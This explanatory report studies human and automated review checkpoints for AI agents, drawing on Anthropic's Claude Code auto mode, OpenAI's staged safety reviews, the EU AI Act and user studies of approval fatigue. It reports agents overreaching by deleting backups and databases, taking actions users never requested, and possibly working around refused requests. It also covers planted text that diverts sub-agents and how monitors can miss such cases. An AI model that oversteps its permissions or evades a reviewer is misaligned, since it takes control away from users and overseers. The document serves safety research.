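The 26% relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the system that did the work also helped grade it. An outside assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Anthropic plans to give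 outside evaluators who work inside the company access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Self-modification is harder to review at this scale than in a research system. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a reviewer can trace a modified agent to one parent and compare their scores. In a company, many agents contribute to shared software and produce more code than people can read closely. A reviewer can check an edit to the training code for errors, but its effect on the next model's behaviour may appear only after training. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

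Review may have to cover whole models as well as individual edits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The commitment would work like an acceptance gate for a whole generation of models.

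The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure does not reflect the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. It also would not reflect improvements to a harness, the software around a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, more than doubled its SWE-bench score while its model, and therefore its pretraining loss, stayed the same.

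Some members of Congress want to prohibit this kind of development. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

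Such a ban would need to define AI-driven self-improvement, and Lorica asks what should count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not yet built one. Under that definition, a ban wouldn't apply to work Claude leads under human supervision. A ban based on the share of work that AI leads could already apply, but regulators would need a way to measure that share without relying on the companies' own models.

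## Review checkpoints and where to place them

A review checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person or an automated reviewer approves the next step. Plenty of features resemble one without stopping anything. A real checkpoint passes four tests:

1. The run waits. Nothing past the checkpoint happens until the reviewer answers.
2. The reviewer sees the actual action and its likely effect, and doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of them.
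3. The agent can't approve its own request, either directly or through another agent it controls.
4. Silence doesn't count as consent. If nobody answers, the action doesn't run.

A notification fails the first test because the agent carries on while somebody reads the message. A log also fails, although it helps people work out afterwards what happened. A stop button halts work already under way, so somebody has to notice a problem first. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a stop button for the company's research systems that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but an agent can delete a database in much less time.

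### One vendor's gate

Anthropic documents the gate in Claude Code's auto mode in enough detail to apply the four tests. The gate passes the first test for every action that reaches the reviewer, because the reviewer decides before the action runs.

It only partly passes the second test. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the results of earlier calls, which might contain planted text. As a result, if the agent asks to delete a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

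A separate model makes the decision, so the agent can't approve its own actions. That model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. The gate also passes the last test, because Claude Code ends the run if repeated blocks send the decision back to the user and the session has no user to ask.

### Six positions

A checkpoint can come at several points in an agent's work, and each gives the reviewer a different view.

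| Checkpoint | What the reviewer can see | Harm that may already have happened | How often it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent carries out a plan | The whole approach, but not the exact commands | Little, if the agent has only read files | Once per task, or more if the plan changes |
| Before each action | The exact command, but often not what it is leading up to | Anything that earlier actions did | Up to hundreds of times a day |
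| Before handing work to another agent | The instructions for that agent, and whether they match the user's request | Anything the first agent did | Once per sub-agent |
| Before merging code | The complete change and its test results | Anything outside the code, such as deleted data or a sent email | Once per finished change |
| Before a change to the agent itself | The new package, instruction or setting, but not all its later effects | None from the change itself | Rarely, unless the agent often rewrites itself |
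| Before release | Test results from many runs, and records of earlier use | Harm during training and staff use | Once per version |

The checkpoint at delegation is easy to overlook. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent tells a sub-agent to delete 30 named branches from the team's shared copy. A reviewer watching the sub-agent sees that instruction in place of the user's message, so the deletion looks fully authorised. The mistake is easiest to see at the handoff, where a reviewer can compare the instruction with what the user said.

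Anthropic's reviewer can block the handoff to a sub-agent. It also examines the sub-agent's actions when the work comes back, in case planted text diverted the sub-agent partway through. If it finds a problem at that point, it only adds a warning for the first agent, so this second check is not a checkpoint.

Review before merging suits work that people can inspect and undo. For this reason, Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without review. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, according to Anthropic, and its engineers receive finished changes to review by morning, so one review can cover a whole night's coding.

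### Do people review plans more carefully?

The best evidence that the placement of review checkpoints matters comes from Claude Code, whose users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic suggests that users scrutinise plans more.

Plans might be wrong more often than individual requests. A request to run the tests is usually harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A plan also combines many decisions. If a user would object to 3% of individual decisions, they would object to something in 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶), without paying closer attention. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, since the agent hasn't started work, and they may do it just to ask for a small change.

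But routine requests can't fully explain the 3%, because paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. That experiment didn't include plans, so a fair comparison would still require planting the same mistake in a plan and in a command and counting how often people caught it in each. Without that comparison, the two rates show that users respond differently at the two positions, but not whether they prevent more harm at one of them.

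### How often to stop

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on where to place checks. Each of 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes, both with a single check at the end and with checks that a mathematical model had placed along the way. The intermediate checks reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

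An earlier study with eight people suggests why. When they noticed a mistake, they usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. A late check therefore leaves more to redo. But checking every step also takes effort, and one participant would rather have done the task personally than check everything.

A simplified calculation, which ignores the time needed to find an error, shows the trade-off. Suppose that a check takes *c* seconds, a step takes *s* seconds, and each step has a small chance *q* of going wrong. With a check every *k* steps, the extra time per step is approximately

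*c*/*k* + *q* × *s* × (*k* + 1)/2

The first term is the time spent checking, and the second is the time spent redoing work. The total is lowest when *k* = √(2*c*/(*q* × *s*)). If a check and a step each take 20 seconds and 2% of steps go wrong, the user should check every 10 steps. On a 30-step task, checking and redoing would then take about two minutes. A single check at the end would raise this to about three minutes, and a check after every step would raise it to about ten.

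As agents become more reliable, the best gap between checks grows. If only 0.5% of steps went wrong in this example, the best gap would double to 20 steps. But the calculation treats every mistake as lost time, so it leaves out harm that redoing a step can't reverse, such as the deletion of a database. Zhou and colleagues likewise measured time and preference, not harm prevented.

### Reversibility and reach

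That gap is the basis of another way to place checkpoints, which depends on whether people can undo an action and how far its effects reach. The argument has five premises:

1. Reviewers have limited attention, so they can't examine every action carefully.
2. If people can fully undo a mistake, finding it later costs only time.
3. If nobody can undo a mistake, only a check before the action can prevent the harm.
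4. The more people and systems an action affects, the more harm it can do before anyone undoes it.
5. Somebody can tell in advance how reversible and far-reaching an action is.

If these hold, checkpoints belong before actions that are hard to undo or that affect people other than the user. Other actions can wait for a review of the finished work.

Many programmers already work roughly this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Interviewees also considered whether they could recover using a backup or version control. The researchers relied on these accounts and did not observe the participants at work.

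Anthropic's scale for grading harm in real sessions combines the same two criteria. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's computer scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because whether a command can be undone depends on the circumstances in which it runs as well as the command itself. A command that discards unsaved changes to a project does nothing if there are none. Claude Code now shows its reviewer the state of the project before such a command runs. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts tell users whether and how they could reverse an action.

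Reading is a difficult case for the second premise. It seems reversible because it changes nothing, but nobody can make a secret private again once it has reached the wrong person. Of the survey's respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

### A chain of harmless steps

Suppose an agent is fixing tests on a computer whose disk is full. It deletes a database's backup to free space, which seems safe because the agent could make a new backup from the intact database. A test then fails, and the agent empties the database to start again. This also seems safe to a reviewer who remembers that the database had a backup. Either action alone would have been recoverable, but together they destroy the data.

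Placing checkpoints by reversibility still works here, but only if the reviewer reassesses reversibility before every action. By the second step the backup is gone, so emptying the database is now irreversible and needs approval. Claude Code's reviewer sees the earlier command that deleted the backup, and it treats several commands joined together as one action. But it doesn't see the output of earlier commands, so it may have no evidence that this was the only backup.

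Other chains have no decisive last step. An agent might send the same wrong email to 5,000 customers, one at a time. The last email is no worse than the first, so a reviewer who judged each one separately would have no reason to stop at any particular point. Reach has to be measured as a running total, for example by requiring the agent to get approval after every 20 emails.

A plan review could catch either chain if the plan included it. But the full disk and the failing test came up during the work, so the plan probably wouldn't have mentioned either deletion. Reviewing plans and reviewing irreversible actions therefore catch different mistakes, and a long task may need both.

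The position of a checkpoint also affects how much a refusal rules out. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether its new method respected those refusals. Rejecting a command rules out one action, while rejecting a plan can rule out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users choose between the two, so that a user could forbid either reading the password file or any solution that needs a password.

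When the reviewer blocks an action in Claude Code, the harness instructs the agent to find a safer path without working around the block. The reviewer still checks later actions, but to catch a workaround it has to recognise that a new command serves the purpose it already refused.

### Reviews that change by stage

Review can also move as evidence about a system accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts a year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The three stages of review appear in Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

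1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

Only the first stage is a checkpoint, because in the later stages a patient may already have the medicine by the time a doctor notices a mistake. The risk is fairly low because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which a patient can stop using. If that list stays fixed while review loosens, it works like an effect ceiling.

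A hundred patients provide little evidence about rare errors. If doctors found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients with no serious errors, the limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that doctors notice every serious error and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions set a separate review threshold for each class of drug. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor had to check the first 250 renewals in a class before the system could act alone, and about 10% of prescriptions at random after that. A good record with one class therefore didn't reduce the initial review of another. Separate thresholds would also suit agents, because an agent's record at editing code is little evidence of how it will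 handle a live database.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development and deployment into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage, according to a Japanese-language article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Move | What the model can newly reach | What OpenAI examines first |
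|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The internet, staff messages on Slack, company source code and internal systems | Whether the model gets around safety restrictions, how it behaves in replays of real Codex work, and how easily people can monitor it |
| From staff use to release | Many more users, tasks and settings, including users who want to cause harm | Wider safety tests, warnings from monitoring during staff use and, for the most capable models, outside tests |

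Staff use produces evidence for the release decision, but it is also a risk because the model can now affect the systems OpenAI uses to build its products. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage and generally requires staff using Codex to have an automated reviewer check risky actions. So the review before staff use doesn't replace the checkpoints before individual actions.

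Barring a model from approving its own promotion can still leave the decision with the company that benefits from releasing it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Outside tests give the reviewers independent evidence, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

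A review before staff use also comes too late to prevent harm during training. OpenAI published guidelines for an earlier review checkpoint in September 2026, while it had paused training of its most capable models after one gained internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

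### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it operates.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control.

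None of these general duties requires a checkpoint before each action. A company might satisfy them with a trained supervisor who watches the system and can stop it. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although some police and border uses are exempt. A general coding agent usually falls outside Article 14 because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use under the Act.

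Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

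## How well people review agent actions

Under Article 14, the people who oversee an AI system are expected to stay alert, which is hard when an agent asks for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs when a person must approve many requests, and it can result in a checkpoint that stops very little.

To measure how well people review agent actions, researchers need requests for which they already know the right answer. Two experiments reported in 2026 used such requests. People blocked 13.6% of the bad requests in one and up to 59.6% in the other.

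### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of Claude Code's automated reviewer on the same commands.

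| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the total number of commands each side blocked, along with the 800 that only the automated reviewer blocked and the 6 that only a tester blocked. The other entries can be calculated by subtraction. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89.0%. If each command had needed approval from both, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6%: the 137 that both blocked, plus the 800 and the 6. Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, and that person would have had to answer every prompt.

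A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been independent of the automated reviewer's. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't state that it chose at random where in the session each dangerous command appeared, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

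The 13.6% may understate how well developers review their own agents. The testers worked on unfamiliar code in an environment built for the study, so they had less chance of noticing that a command was out of place, and they had nothing to lose if it ran. Their programming experience is also unclear. They are "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them.

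Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article doesn't describe the dangerous commands, and a different selection might have shifted the comparison in either direction. It also doesn't report how often harmless prompts in the same sessions were blocked, so the experiment measures only one of the two kinds of error.

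Data from users working on their own code partly address the objection about stakes. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was about as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. The users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much more dangerous than average.

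### What approval rates can show

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention on its own, because it depends on how many requests deserve approval as well as on how carefully people read them. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex. However, if an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 20 are harmless but mistaken, a user who reads them all and rejects those 30 also has an approval rate of 97%. Rejecting 30 requests at random, without reading any, gives the same rate but will usually stop none of the harmful ones.

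Many users take steps to avoid prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which allow almost as much. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

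Some of these choices may be sensible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and a user whose agent runs in a container may have little reason to approve each command. But the 97% covers only the prompts people still see, and nobody reviews individual actions in a session with prompts off.

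A rising approval rate is equally hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments per review on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

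Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation for the rising approval rate, because reviewers who were only adjusting their trust should have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But the drop in comments may not mean that reviewers inspected the code less closely. Reviewers comment when they find problems, so better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals. The agents received updates during the seven-month study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They acknowledge that the rising approval rate would be rational if the agents improved.

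### When users write the rules

Users who dislike permission prompts could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and banking. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach.

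Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, 44 people saw only the 10 actions that a model referred to them, which included all the overreach. In the third, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

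People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those who reviewed the actions the model referred to them blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Most of the necessary actions ran under all three designs.

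The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. The table shows what happened to the 245 overreach actions in this group (7 for each of 35 people).

| Rule covering the action | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 ran because a participant approved them by hand. Participants who wrote rules approved 66.8% of the prompts they saw for overreach actions, compared with 40.3% for participants who reviewed every action.

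Part of this difference could come from selection, since the strictest people had used "never" and didn't see those prompts. But selection can't explain why a larger share of all overreach actions ran in the rule-writing group (60.4%) than in the other (40.3%). Yan's study can't establish the cause. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

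With an "ask" rule, people can approve overreach that a "never" rule would have blocked. None of the tasks required private information, so "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that category without stopping any useful work. Ten of the 35 rule-writers chose "never" for it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they couldn't know which requests would come. But people didn't always stick to their earlier preferences when a request arrived. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take an action, then set a rule that required their approval for it. Participants approved 24 of those actions.

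The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. Participants who wrote rules took 128.8 seconds on average, including the time spent writing them, compared with 142.1 seconds for those who approved everything. This difference could be due to chance.

The simulation involved no real money or data, and participants received $10 for about 11 minutes. Some may also have disagreed with the definition of overreach. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task but which many travellers would welcome. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, this group's blocking rate would be about 68%.

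Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone, which could have biased the comparison. But the gap was larger in the original randomised sample, at 25.0 points.

### What developers say they do

Developers have more reason than most people to understand what an agent is asking for. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance.

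Careful code review is therefore weak evidence that someone checks actions carefully. Wu and colleagues point out that a reviewer can read a code change after the agent has made it and return to it later, while approving an action means predicting its effect, often in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected diffs (displays of exactly which lines changed) were, however, less likely to approve requests to read secrets or run destructive commands without scrutiny.

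Developers also seem to pay closer attention when the risk is higher. The share who often approved without close review was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or outside services, at 36%. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be a good use of time, so the survey measures how common this habit is, not how often it leads to mistakes.

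Of the developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps informed developers watch the agent as it works instead of studying each request, but the survey can't test this.

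Salerno and colleagues asked people how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

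These accounts suggest that people often approve the same request repeatedly because they are tired or short of time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against products that learn from past approvals and treat them as the user's preferences. Such a product could permanently allow actions that a tired user approved out of habit.

Reviewers may also overstate their performance in self-reports, because people who miss a problem often don't know it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed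 the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. The study tested the review of finished code, but overconfidence could affect the review of permission requests in the same way.

### Why detection differed so much

Professional testers in Anthropic's experiment caught clearly dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. Surprisingly, people without software experience did better in Yan's experiment, where they stopped minor overreach, such as a $12 travel insurance policy, 59.6% of the time. Fatigue within a session explains little of this difference, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even when they saw the command early.

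One likely reason is that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's test than in Yan's. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of 18 actions (39%) were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts, so a tester might approve dozens of harmless requests before reaching it.

People tend to miss rare targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task, people were four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Experience doesn't remove the effect, which research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also found in trained radiologists and airport security officers. The reason may be that attention drifts, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Low prevalence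 targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* from an experiment with 60 people. All of this research used images, and reading a command is a different task, but people reviewing an agent's approval prompts also see a long run of harmless cases.

Yan's participants also read plain descriptions that included the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved, whereas a coding agent's prompt usually shows a command, which may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains.

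People also had different tasks in the two experiments. Yan's participants only supervised, and they had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. Anthropic's testers believed they were taking part in a coding study, so the prompts interrupted their main task, which is closer to how developers encounter prompts at work.

Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But the comparison does show that people can review agents' actions under some conditions. They did much better when they had only a few plainly worded requests to review, each with a high chance of being wrong, and no other work to do, conditions that are almost entirely absent from real coding sessions.

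### What would make human review better

Better approval prompts can make a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file to spot the violation.

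| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

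Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising the same facts had a less certain benefit. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reorganising didn't help when a violation depended on several linked steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either display.

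At the median pace, answering 100 requests a day would take about 55 minutes with the best prompt, compared with 27 with the short description, and users already avoid the quicker prompts. Half the requests in the study were unsafe. Unsafe requests are rare in ordinary use, so people would probably miss a larger share of them there.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new way to display the steps of a web-browsing agent. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In the researchers' tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each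 statement about a consequence to the recorded events behind it, so that reviewers can check it.

Showing people fewer requests would leave more time for each one, and if a filter removed mostly harmless requests, bad ones would be less rare among the rest. In Yan's experiment, the model's referrals raised the proportion of overreach from 39% to 70% of the requests people saw, yet these people blocked slightly less of it than people who saw every request. Overreach was already common in that experiment, so a filter might help more in real use, where the proportion starts much lower. But even a good filter might not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in image-search experiments can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in one trial out of ten.

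The same paper describes seven changes to the task that were meant to fix the low-prevalence effect. Having two people search together did not help. Neither did forcing people to respond more slowly, which is a reason to doubt that a delay before the "approve" button would help. The only change that worked was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

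A harness could occasionally show fake dangerous requests and tell users at once if they approved one. This might make users review more carefully, but the effect might not last. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The fake requests would also add to the number of prompts, which is what tires people.

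Rules that settle decisions in advance can eliminate prompts. Yan suggests showing users examples of the requests that an "ask" rule would send back to them, so they understand which decisions they are postponing. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the product could propose a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, so repeated clicks would not count as consent.

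When people can undo an action, checking it later may be better than adding another approval prompt. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers kept or audited a log of their agents' actions, although 57.9% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted persistent records. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams review these logs alongside the code. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals, but neither group tested its proposals.

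Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode. Such changes are few enough that a reviewer could spend several minutes on each. None of the approval experiments tested reviews that long.

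## How well automated reviewers do

Claude Code's automated reviewer caught 89% of the clearly dangerous commands that most paid testers approved. It does much worse when a command looks ordinary and is wrong only because it touches something the user wanted left alone. In tests published in November 2026, the reviewers in three widely used coding agents approved more than half of such actions, mostly because nobody had given them the rules those actions broke.

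### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic's *permission modes* and the company's engineering article of March 2026 describe how auto mode handles each action an agent proposes:

1. The user's permission rules decide wherever they match, except that the harness sets aside allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Actions that only read something, and edits to ordinary files in the project folder, run without review.
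3. Everything else goes to the reviewer's quick check, which answers yes or no without reasoning.
4. Anything the quick check flags goes to the slower check, which reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.
5. If the reviewer still objects, the action doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason.

Splitting the review into a quick check and a slower one saves money because most actions pass the quick check, so the reviewer seldom has to reason at length. The prompts for the two checks differ only in their final instruction, so the slower check can reuse most of the computation from the quick one.

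The reviewer is a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make the fix. A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the chat, but the message has to name the specific danger. Telling the agent that it can force-push (overwrite the history of a shared branch) doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch, and the permission normally covers only one push.

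### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the results of the calls, which might contain planted text. By November 2026 it also read CLAUDE.md, and the harness left out simple lookups.

The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when Anthropic also let it read the agent's explanations and results. Anthropic's engineers suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame events its own way. The reviewer usually doesn't need the results. For example, if a file contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer never sees the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask for them to be sent there.

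OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can look up missing facts itself. The reviewer judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox or do something else that needs approval, so it has fewer decisions to make.

### What happens after repeated blocks

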